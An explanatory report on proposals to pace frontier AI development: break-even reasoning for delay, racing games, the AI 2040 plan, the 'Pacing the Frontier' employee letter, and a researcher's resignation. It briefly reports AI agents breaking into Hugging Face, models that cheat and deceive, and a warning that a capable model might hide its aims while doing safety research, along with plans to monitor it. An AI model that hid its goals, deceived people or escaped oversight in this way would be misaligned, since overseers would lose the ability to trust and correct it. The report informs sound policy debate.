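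Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slower progress so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. Geoff Penington, a researcher at OpenAI, used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, but he wrote in a comment reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, "Right now I kind of wish it was harder."

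### A break-even rule for delay

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much danger it removes. As an illustration, a delay of *d* years is worth it if

*r* × *Y* > *d*

where *r* is the cut in the probability of catastrophe and *Y* is the number of years of AI's benefits that a catastrophe would destroy. With 50 years at stake, a one-year delay that cuts the risk by three percentage points saves 0.03 × 50 = 1.5 years on average, so it passes. A one-point cut saves only half a year, so it fails. The break-even point is a cut of two points.

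The rule also limits how long a delay a person can justify. The median AI researcher in Grace and colleagues' survey put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5%. Even if a delay removed that risk, it would save only 2.5 years on average, which would not justify waiting until the 2040s. In an example from the AI Futures Project, regulation cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. That would save 17.5 years on average, so someone who believed those figures could accept a delay of more than a decade.

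People also disagree about how many years are at stake. A 70-year-old who counts only the 15 years she expects to live would need a one-year delay to cut the risk by almost seven percentage points before she accepted it. If she counted a thousand years of benefits to her descendants, a cut of just over 0.1 points would be enough.

Under the rule, each year of delay means losing a full year of AI's benefits, which is too pessimistic if people keep their existing tools. If they lose only a quarter of a year's benefits, a one-point cut in risk easily justifies a year's delay. Delay can also increase other dangers. Alexander points out that advanced AI might help prevent nuclear war or engineered pandemics. If waiting a year lowered the risk from AI by three points but raised these other risks by two, the net cut would be only one point, too little to justify the delay if a full year's benefits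 were lost.

How much a delay would reduce the risk is the hardest figure to estimate, because it depends on how people use the extra time. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger, but Kokotajlo thinks even a decade would probably be too short if only humans did the research. The danger of not delaying is also uncertain. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues accept that there is evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research, but find it less clear how much this automation would speed up improvements in AI's abilities.

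### Why a company that wants to slow down may still race

Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race. In each cell below, the first number is how good the result is for A and the second is how good it is for B.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if both slowed. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios uses the term for the AI companies' situation.

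The result changes if a lone racer gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because its managers expect to lose control of what they build.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A and B each do best by slowing down if the other slows down, and by racing if the other races. This is called an assurance game. With these numbers, A should slow down if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to slow down. Two companies that both want to slow down could still race for years because neither trusts the other.

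Verification is enough to solve the assurance game, because neither company has a reason to race once inspectors show that the other has slowed. Inspection alone doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because a company that learns its rival has slowed can still gain by racing. Cheating must also carry a penalty. A penalty worth 2 points would reduce the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2 and turn the dilemma into the assurance game.

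A renewed race can also serve as the penalty for cheating. Suppose the companies collect these payoffs every month for ten months, and both go back to racing as soon as one catches the other cheating. A company that keeps to the deal gets 30 points in total. A company caught after one month of cheating gets 13, which is 4 for that month and 1 for each of the nine months of racing that follow. A cheater comes out ahead only if it stays hidden for at least seven of the ten months, so it matters more that detection is quick than that it is perfect.

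It is hard to tell which game the real companies are in. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that pacing is "in everyone's interest", but that would be true in both games. The games differ in whether a company would race secretly if it could do so after its rivals had slowed, and public statements are poor evidence about that.

Companies slow down a little on their own. In November 2026, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future models, and delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the law Amodei wants would require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. The gap between that and Anthropic's 14 days suggests how much competition shortens voluntary waits, although Anthropic calls its own wait an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing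 to pace the frontier*, thinks 14 days is far too little. Over six generations of models, those waits would add up to 84 days.

### Building AI carefully instead of leaving it to others

Many worried insiders keep working because they think AI will be safer if careful people build it. Amodei argues that if companies like his held back, people would lose AI's benefits or authoritarian governments would take the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train and test a model, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He therefore thinks a careful developer at the frontier can make everyone safer.

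His strategy is a "race to the top", in which good practices at one company put pressure on the others to follow. For example, when new employees chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's progress also encourages its rivals to go faster, and that a company could set a good example from second place. If Anthropic's example lowered the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points but the pressure it put on rivals raised it by three, the world would be safer without the company. Nobody has measured either effect. The argument for careful building is weaker the more a safety-minded company makes AI advance sooner than its rivals would have managed without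 it.

The argument is no reason to oppose a coordinated slowdown, which would bind less careful developers too.

### A pledge to stop work if enough others do

Employees face the same problem as companies, since one researcher who stops work loses her income and hardly slows AI development. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal published on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, suggests a conditional pledge. Each signatory would promise to stop work on advancing AI models for at least K months, but only if at least N employees of every frontier AI company on the list signed too. The proposal doesn't set either number. Signatories could take leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work but do only safety research.

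They would sign with their real names and prove where they worked, but the names would stay secret until every company had N signatures. Until then, a website would show the number of signatures at each company under labels such as "Org. A". The writer expects even an incomplete count to be taken more seriously than an open letter, because signatories would be agreeing to a personal sacrifice.

The pledge suits researchers who would stop if they knew that others would too. But it has no penalty for signing and then continuing to work, so it would do less to restrain someone who hoped to get ahead while colleagues were away. N is also difficult to set. A walkout by 20 people would barely affect a company with thousands of employees, but if N were 1,000, the pledge might never take effect, because a shortfall at one company would block it.

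Signatories could lose their jobs, and foreign researchers on some US work visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China might face worse consequences. The writer knows of no way to check where signatories work without some risk of exposing them, and is asking for comments rather than collecting signatures. One reader objected that progress may depend more on computing power than on researchers. The writer agreed that there may not be much time left for a walkout to have a large effect.

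### The plan to delay superintelligence to 2040

The AI Futures Project wants governments to coordinate a slowdown in AI development. In July 2026, it published *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario that it recommends rather than predicts. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field, from 2030 to 2040.

In 2029, the two countries declare where their AI chips are, admit each other's inspectors and pause all new training, while existing models keep running. Research restarts in 2030 under four principles:

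- Developers go slowly enough to be confident that each step is safe.
- They publish almost everything about how they train their models.
- Companies in many countries catch up with the leaders.
- Each side can destroy the other's new data centres if the deal collapses.

To make the last principle work without a war, China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. In 2035, development would pause again, with AI at the level of top human experts. Large numbers of these systems would then work on aligning AI with people's intentions. Careful progress towards superintelligence would resume in 2040.

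The plan relies on verification because neither country trusts the other. According to 80,000 Hours, about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres, which are hard to hide. The table shows estimates that *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) takes from the plan's supporting documents. The takeover risks are medians from Eli Lifland, one of the plan's six authors, and the last column shows the range across five of the six.

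| Policy | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of AI takeover | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 75% | 25–50% |
| Leading company spends part of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 60% | 10–20% |
| US regulation slows US companies | About 1.5 years | 55% | 8–25% |
| US sabotages China's programme | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
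| Verified US–China slowdown | About 6 years | 28% | 3–15% |

Compared with racing, the verified slowdown cuts the risk by 47 percentage points. With 50 years at stake, that saves an expected 23.5 years, so a ten-year delay is worthwhile under the break-even rule. But most AI researchers put the danger far below 75%, and Lifland is not confident in the exact figures.

By his estimates, the first few months of delay are also the most valuable. US regulation would add half a year and cut risk by 20 percentage points, while the international deal would add another four and a half years and cut risk by 27 more. Some of each reduction comes from measures other than delay, such as openness about research, but the figures suggest that a modest slowdown could be worthwhile even if the full plan fails.

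### Delayed cures

People with serious illnesses would bear much of the harm from a slowdown. If AI would otherwise cure a disease that kills a million people a year, a one-year delay would result in a million more deaths. Reducing the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save about eight million lives on average, but it is much harder to know whether a delay has achieved that reduction.

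Supporters of a slowdown reply that medical progress would not have to stop. In one of the AI Futures Project's proposals for the United States, companies would use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers, who could include medical researchers. Alexander, who helped write parts of the 2040 plan, imagines cancer cures by 2035 even under that plan.

That prediction depends on AI producing enormous economic growth while development is slow. The plan projects that the US economy will grow by about 50% in a single year. Hamamoto reports that the economic commentator James Pethokoukis considers this close to "science fantasy". If Pethokoukis is right, patients might wait much longer than Alexander expects. The objection is therefore much stronger against a ten-year delay than against a few months of extra testing.

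### China and the American lead

Leavy (2026) states a common objection in his title, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Anthropic shares part of this concern, since it wants the United States to protect its advantage in computing power so that democracies set the rules for AI.

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* replies that the United States has about ten times China's computing power, and that the safety measures campaigners are asking for would use 1% or 2% of it. The paper makes a good case for testing and reporting rules, but its calculation doesn't cover a long pause by the United States alone.

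The AI Futures Project argues that if the United States slowed down alone, China would slow down too, because Chinese companies learn from American models and may steal American methods. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and pauses for a year. If China's progress falls to half speed, it gains six months and the United States keeps a three-month lead. If China doesn't slow down, it ends the year three months ahead. The case for pausing alone therefore depends heavily on how much Chinese companies rely on American work, which is uncertain.

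In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but questions how a small lead in AI models would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. A mutual agreement would avoid much of the problem of stopping alone. Alexander thinks China might accept one because it is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position.

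### Power for leading companies or governments

A slowdown could protect whoever is ahead when it begins. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for pacing. Even if Amodei's motives are sincere, the rules he prefers may still help his company.

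Giving the task to governments creates a different danger. Séb Krier, a commentator on AI policy, warned that the 2040 plan could expand state power in the name of transparency. Its authors replied that governments already have strong powers over AI companies, and that openness would let the public see how governments used those powers. The plan also lets smaller companies catch up, which would weaken today's leading companies.

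The AI Futures Project admits that some rules are easier to abuse than others. A government could punish a company it disliked by declaring its models too risky. It would find that harder under a rule that set the same limit on research computing power for every company. Fixed limits are therefore safer where people distrust their government, though assessing models individually could match the danger more closely.

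### A pause that never ends

Some supporters of pacing share the fear that temporary limits would become permanent. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy backed preparations for a slowdown but promised to "fight to ensure we don't pause forever". A fixed end date would ease this fear, but it could force development to restart before the systems were safe. The 2040 plan has a target date but doesn't fully remove the fear, because the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved.

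Alexander worries more that an agreement would collapse too soon. New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, broke down in 2023 and expired in 2026. Chips and training methods also keep improving, so eventually a small group could build dangerous AI with equipment that inspectors would never find.

If an agreement collapsed, the world could end up worse off than if nobody had slowed down, because countries would resume the race with far more computing power than before. The 2040 plan therefore makes new data centres easy to destroy. Because an agreement might collapse, Alexander wants countries to get what they need from it within a decade or two, which would require researchers to make quick progress on safety.

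### Safety research that needs stronger models

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked for one. The models of the time could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, so he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models do cheat and deceive, which gives researchers something to study, so he thinks extra time would now be useful.

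The AI Futures Project prefers a gradual slowdown to an immediate and indefinite halt for a similar reason. Expert-level AI could do much of the safety research, so the project's plan allows progress up to that level before the long pause. This requires researchers to trust systems whose safety they have not yet established. Kokotajlo warns that a capable model might hide its real aims until it no longer needed to, in which case its research could be misleading too. The plan would keep these systems in guarded data centres and have AI from other companies monitor them.

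The need for stronger models is a reason to time a slowdown carefully. The AI Futures Project thinks extra time is most valuable late in AI development, when AI can help with the research and mistakes are most dangerous. But waiting until then is risky if automated AI research moves so fast that governments recognize the moment only after it has passed.

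## Open letters signed by AI company employees

By early August 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to help prepare the means to slow AI down. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an earlier open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Three other well-known letters, from 2023 and 2025, had signatories from well beyond the companies.

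### The letters of 2023 and 2025

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If the companies refused, it wanted governments to impose the pause. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not.

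Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. This time Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who run those three companies, all signed. Signing did not commit them to any particular action, because someone can call a risk a global priority and still think their own company should keep building.

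In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. In *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, Nolan (2025) reports more than 1,000 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. None of the prominent supporters she names worked at a frontier AI company.

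There seems to be no published count of the AI company employees who signed any of these letters. But the leaders of the three companies signed the one that asked for no specific action and did not sign the two that would have halted their main work. *Pacing the Frontier* is in between, because it makes a specific request, but only for preparation.

### The argument and the request

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The statement is about 150 words long, and its argument has five steps:

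1. The leading AI companies think they could be close to automating AI research.
2. AI might then improve faster than people can learn to understand or control it.
3. Society may therefore need extra time to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight.
4. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.
5. The technical and governance tools for slowing everyone down together don't exist yet.

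The signatories end by asking the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. A reader who thinks the first two steps are merely possible can still accept the conclusion, because the tools would take time to build and nobody would have to use them.

The statement gives no examples of such tools. A technical tool might build on work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. According to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the statement, MIRI's research indicates that a model's internal calculations can be reproduced exactly if the developer reports enough information about them. An inspector could then rerun a sample of a company's calculations and check the results against what the company declared.

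Governance tools might include an exemption from antitrust law, because rivals who agree to delay their products can look like an illegal cartel. Geoff Penington of OpenAI and Stephanie Chan of Google both mention antitrust law as an obstacle to coordination. This obstacle is one reason for employees to address a government and not just their own managers.

The signatories don't ask anyone to slow down now. They also don't say what would justify a slowdown, who would decide, or how likely a catastrophe is. Some readers thought they were asking for more. CBS News titled its report *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* (2026), but the statement contains no such call. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders called the proposed mechanism "a pause button" in a letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and told them to pause immediately. Peter Wildeford of the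 AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause."

Signatories who want a "slowdown" may not want AI to improve more slowly than it does today. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, says that he and most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "much faster than even today's". His comment is reproduced in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a second commentary by Mowshowitz. For example, if automated research would make AI improve ten times as fast as it does now, pacing might limit it to three times as fast. Someone with Ball's view could sign *Pacing the Frontier* and might still answer "faster" if a survey asked how the pace of AI should change from today's.

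### The signatories

By the end of the first day, *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The other 18 included employees of Microsoft, Amazon and smaller AI companies such as Thinking Machines, Inherent and Mistral. Almost a quarter of all signatories (267) signed anonymously.

Anthropic's signatories included Amodei and four of his co-founders. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, signed, as did Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Google's signatories included Anca Dragan, who leads its work on AI safety and alignment, and Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* reports that Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever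 signed in the following days. The article also attributes remarks to Sutskever that match Dawn Song's comment, so its account of him may be unreliable.

Safety researchers are prominent on the list, as are people whose work makes the models more capable. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first and largest stage of training at Anthropic, wrote that the models do more of his team's work every month, including designing and analyzing experiments. Recruiters, salespeople and a lawyer also signed.

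Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, Axios reported, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the result. The signatures are therefore better evidence of what employees would support than of what they would have written themselves.

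News reports give different totals because the list stayed open to new signatures. It had 1,134 names on the evening of 28 July, 1,224 the next day and 1,293 on the morning of 30 July. The software developer Simon Willison gave a total of 1,324 in a post at the start of August. Anhata Rooprai of Reuters reported more than 1,100 signatories on the day of publication, so the organisers had probably collected most of the names privately beforehand.

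### What share of employees signed

The AI researcher Andrew Trask estimated participation on the first evening by dividing the number of signatories from each company by the number of people LinkedIn listed as working there. Mowshowitz reproduces his figures.

| Company | Share who signed | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
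| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
| All three | 4.2% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

These percentages are rough. People describe their own jobs on LinkedIn, so its counts can include former employees who haven't updated their profiles and omit employees who don't have one. If a fifth of the Anthropic profiles were out of date and no employees were missing, the company's true rate would be about 12%. Trask also counted signatories by searching the web page for each company's name, which can count a person twice if the name appears in both their job title and their listed employer.

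The figure for Google DeepMind may also be too high, because most of the signatories in that row gave their employer only as "Google", and at least one works for Google Cloud, a different part of the business. If 50 of the 199 worked outside Google DeepMind, its rate would be about 1.5%.

A company-wide percentage can also hide large differences between jobs. If 300 of 2,000 researchers and 30 of 8,000 other employees signed at a hypothetical company, the overall rate would be 3.3%, about the same as OpenAI's, but the rate among researchers would be 15%. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people and points out that far more than 4% of the best-known names signed. Nobody has published participation rates by type of job, which would show whether the people closest to the research were the most willing to sign.

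### Why the count is a floor

Employees may be missing from a petition because they never heard about it, because they agree but avoid signing things in public, or because they think the idea is foolish. Anthropic's 9.8% is therefore a minimum for the share of employees who agree, and the actual share could be much higher.

Very different levels of agreement could produce the same number of signatures. Suppose 60% of a company's employees agree with a statement, half of those see it before the signatures are counted, and a third of that half sign it. Then 10% of employees have signed. About 10% would also have signed if only 20% agreed, but 70% of those saw the statement and 70% of those who saw it signed.

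The statement was widely reported on 28 July, yet only 190 more people had signed by early August, so not having heard of it can't explain why most employees didn't sign. Some may have seen little point in adding their name to a list of about 1,250, and others may have disagreed with the statement.

Even as a minimum estimate, the number of signatures could slightly overstate sincere agreement. Anthropic's chief executive signed, which may have encouraged some of his employees to sign something they only half believed. His signing may also help explain why Anthropic's participation rate was five times Google DeepMind's. Other possible reasons are that Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI and that the organisers had better contacts there.

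An anonymous survey of a random sample of employees, with "disagree" as an option, would measure opinion much better than the letter does. The letter is stronger evidence that some people with real influence over frontier AI support preparing a slowdown than it is of how common that support is. Its signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

### Who stayed away

Neither Altman nor Hassabis was on the first day's list, but their absence is poor evidence that they objected. Altman had already spoken in favour of pacing, and his company endorsed the statement. Two weeks earlier, Hassabis had proposed an industry-funded standards body, overseen by the federal government, to test models before release, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Chan wrote in her comment that Hassabis had publicly supported having the ability to slow down.

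The most noticeable absence was xAI, Musk's AI company. None of its employees appeared on the list, although Musk had signed the much more demanding letter of March 2023. xAI's staff may have disagreed with the statement, feared their employer's reaction or never received an invitation.

Named opponents inside the companies are hard to find in the coverage, but that doesn't mean there were few. An Anthropic employee who attacked the statement would have publicly contradicted her chief executive, and one who was merely unconvinced could stay silent without consequence. The most critical insiders on record signed the statement, but with reservations.

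A competing letter came from companies rather than employees. On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that open models, which anyone can download and modify, help American developers and people who defend against cyberattacks. Axios reported that Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI joined a letter making this case. The AI Daily Brief noted that Anthropic did not sign it.

OpenAI backed both letters within about a week. The positions are compatible if the open models are ones the world can already handle and only the most advanced research slows down, but they conflict if the open models are close to the frontier. Developers cannot recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, and someone outside an agreement to slow research could use the model to continue that research.

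### The range of views behind one text

By the end of the first day, 70 signatories had added personal comments. They agreed that the means to slow AI down should exist, but disagreed about how urgently the world needs them and who should control them.

| Signatory | Employer | View |
|---|---|---|
| Jeremy Hadfield | Anthropic | AI's current pace is not yet dangerous, but it could become so |
| Dawn Song | Meta | Pacing is a potentially extreme measure that the world may never need |
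| Danny Sawyer | Google | Pacing could do more harm than good, so any attempt needs careful planning |
| John Schulman | Thinking Machines | Companies should start designing the mechanisms voluntarily |
| Francesca Surraco | Anthropic | Governments should introduce binding regulation now |
| Dylan Moore | OpenAI | The US should keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance |
| David Clyde | OpenAI | Every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future is frightening |
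| Micah Carroll | OpenAI | The world may soon urgently need a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban |

Hadfield and Clyde would probably disagree about whether AI development should slow down soon. Both signed because signers had to agree only that the means to slow it should exist. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, went further than most, saying that the world is "locked in a deadly race" and must coordinate to slow it in order to survive.

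Signatories also disagreed about what a slowdown should cover. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wasn't sure that automated AI research was the right thing to control, or the only thing. His colleague Brandon Houghton warned that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced systems into private use, where only a few people would have access and outsiders couldn't examine them. To Grace Atwood of Anthropic, slowing down means moving more of the industry's effort into safety, not doing less research.

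Several comments describe changes in the writers' own work. Alex Cloud, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that a year earlier he had written his own code and asked Claude for suggestions, but that he now gives Claude high-level instructions and it runs experiments faster than he ever could. He expects this trend to continue, possibly until AI development involves almost no human input. His account is good evidence of how his job has changed, but what he says about future AI development is a forecast.

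The comments can't show how common each view was among signatories, because only 6% of them commented and those with strong feelings were probably more likely to do so. Views can also change after a person signs. In September, Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). That is much closer to a call for a slowdown than the text he signed in July.

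### The criticism that it understates the danger

Nate Soares of MIRI criticised the statement clause by clause as "softpedaling". He objected mainly to the opening, which says that a dramatically better future is possible but "not guaranteed". He thinks this is a strange way to describe a dispute between experts who put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2–20% and experts who put it at 90% or more. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he argues, the authorities would close it immediately. His summary leaves out the many AI researchers who put the risk below 2%, but the authorities would close a bridge even if its chance of collapse were only 2%.

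Soares also objects to the phrase "emerging risks". He suspects the public will take it to mean models that sometimes hack other companies, while signatories may be thinking of machines that replace humanity. He doubts that security measures or oversight would help much against an AI that was rapidly improving itself. He would have written that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

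Mowshowitz agrees that the opening is too weak and prefers Soares's version of that clause. But he defends the wording as "maximally ambiguous on purpose", because many people would not have signed if it had included the word "stop". People who fear extinction and people who fear cyberattacks can support the same preparations, so the organisers did not need them to agree on the reason. He also replies that security measures can be necessary without being sufficient.

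Whether the ambiguity was wise depends on the letter's purpose. If the aim was to persuade a government to develop tools, a long list of supporters matters more than a precise account of their fears. But the letter is a poor way to tell the public how dangerous insiders think AI is. If it had instead put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and drawn only 300 signatures, readers would have learned more about insiders' estimates of the risk, but less about how many of them support preparing for a slowdown.

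The statement leaves out much of what one signatory, Drake Thomas of Anthropic, thinks about the risks. He puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse, at roughly 40%, though he says the number changes from day to day. He too thinks that preventing mass death is a more pressing motive than realising AI's potential, which is the aim the statement gives. But he endorses the text as written and considers it close to the best that could win such broad agreement.

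Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, disputes the claim that nobody can reasonably slow down alone. He argues that frontier AI is now so dangerous that it is irrational for anyone to keep making it more capable, whatever rivals do. If one company stopped, it would also be easier for others to follow. In August, Mowshowitz did not yet agree, but he was less confident than two weeks earlier. If Irving is right, the statement could do some harm by giving companies a respectable reason to continue until governments act.

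### Suspicion of the signatories' motives

Other critics suspect that AI companies want rules that would keep out smaller competitors, or that talk of danger is a way to advertise how powerful their products are. O'Callahan (2026), a software engineer at Google, replies in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that he signed because he agrees with the statement, and he believes that everyone he knows who signed is sincere. He suspects that some critics prefer to question people's motives because it would be disturbing if insiders really thought the situation was this serious.

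His testimony is evidence against the idea that the signatories are pretending, though it covers only the people he knows. Some of the comments are also hard to explain as advertising. An anonymous signatory from Meta thinks people have exaggerated frontier models' advanced security skills, and signed because even moderately capable models could attack poorly defended hospitals. Anonymous signatories also gain no personal publicity.

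Even sincere employees can help their own companies, but the statement doesn't favour any company yet because it sets no rules. Favouritism will become a risk when someone designs the tools. For example, a limit on how fast each company may advance could preserve the leaders' advantage, while a limit on how advanced any model may be would give others time to catch up. Joseph Krisciunas, a signatory from OpenAI, called his support "conflicted" because he opposes letting companies shape regulation in their own interest and is also wary of governments.

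### Fear of excessive state power

Some opponents saw the statement as a step towards international tyranny, because a system that can slow every AI developer needs considerable power over them. Signatories also took this concern seriously. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines wrote that many proposals for a pause would put control of AI in a few hands. He signed anyway because he thinks a mechanism invented in a crisis would be worse than one people had time to design.

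The policy analyst Samuel Hammond replied that freedom has always depended partly on a shared authority that stops people from killing one another. He expects uncontrolled automated research to threaten liberty much more than pacing would, because such research could concentrate power in whoever controls the best systems, spread weapons of mass destruction or leave AI systems beyond anyone's control. He also points out that no law explicitly forbids a company from letting AI improve itself indefinitely and releasing the result.

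Hammond prefers an industry group with a narrow exemption from competition law. Its members would share safety practices, report incidents, pay for independent testing and follow an agreed procedure for delays. This would leave much of the work to the companies and give officials less power than if developers needed a government licence for every model. The group would not address China initially, which Hammond accepts because he thinks American companies must solve their own coordination problem first.

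He convincingly rebuts the claim that any preparation leads to tyranny, but Drago's worry remains. Companies that could jointly delay a dangerous model could also delay a safe one from a new competitor. An independent body that published its reasons for each delay would make such abuse easier to notice.

### Doubts about whether it would work

Tim Fist, who co-wrote *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, noted that the statement doesn't specify any form of intervention or offer lawmakers conclusive evidence of the danger. He would start by helping government monitor AI development and by enforcing chip export controls. Mowshowitz agrees with those steps but thinks adding such details to the statement would have been a serious mistake. He also wants diplomacy to start early because it takes time.

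A reader of Mowshowitz's commentary doubted that employees could influence a government at all. The reader argued that letters from staff work when they put pressure on managers, as when OpenAI's employees demanded Altman's return after the board dismissed him in 2023. The reader added that physicists who opposed nuclear weapons had much less effect on policy, even though they had built the bomb. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, disagreed, saying that politicians know they don't understand AI well and that a public statement from credible experts helps them justify steps that might otherwise look extreme.

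Both readers may be right. Employees can put pressure on a company that depends on their skills by threatening to leave, but they can't pressure a government that way. A letter can make it easier for politicians who are already worried to act, but it gives other politicians little reason to act.

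## Resignations and personal warnings by AI company researchers

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He was speaking for himself, whereas the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* had agreed on one cautious request to a government. Within hours, a senior colleague who was staying at Anthropic agreed with him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

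### Coxon's resignation

Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He worked on GPT-4o at OpenAI, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, and had been at Anthropic for four months. His job was to make models more capable, so he was not a safety specialist.

He accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. In a passage that TechSpot quotes, he wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People at Anthropic, he said, understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought nobody else would act responsibly.

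In his most quoted claim, he wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes him as saying that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear to him in private.

Coxon asked other researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system "without a rigorous understanding of its mind". He wrote that they could keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions" (Fortune, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, describes this as a call to follow Coxon's lead, but an employee could also respond by staying and pressing for change.

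In interviews he was milder about Anthropic. He called it "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI and said he did not think it was cutting corners now (Gonzales, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, 2026). He also did not think current AI threatened civilisation. He feared that pressure to race would eventually make even a careful company "skip steps in the oversight process" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). He acknowledged that he had revealed no secrets. His resignation is therefore evidence of how he expects competition to affect Anthropic, but not of any specific misconduct there.

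He suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI first agree on limits to automated AI research, with international agreements to follow. He told reporters that the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American companies more viable, according to The Washington Times (2026).

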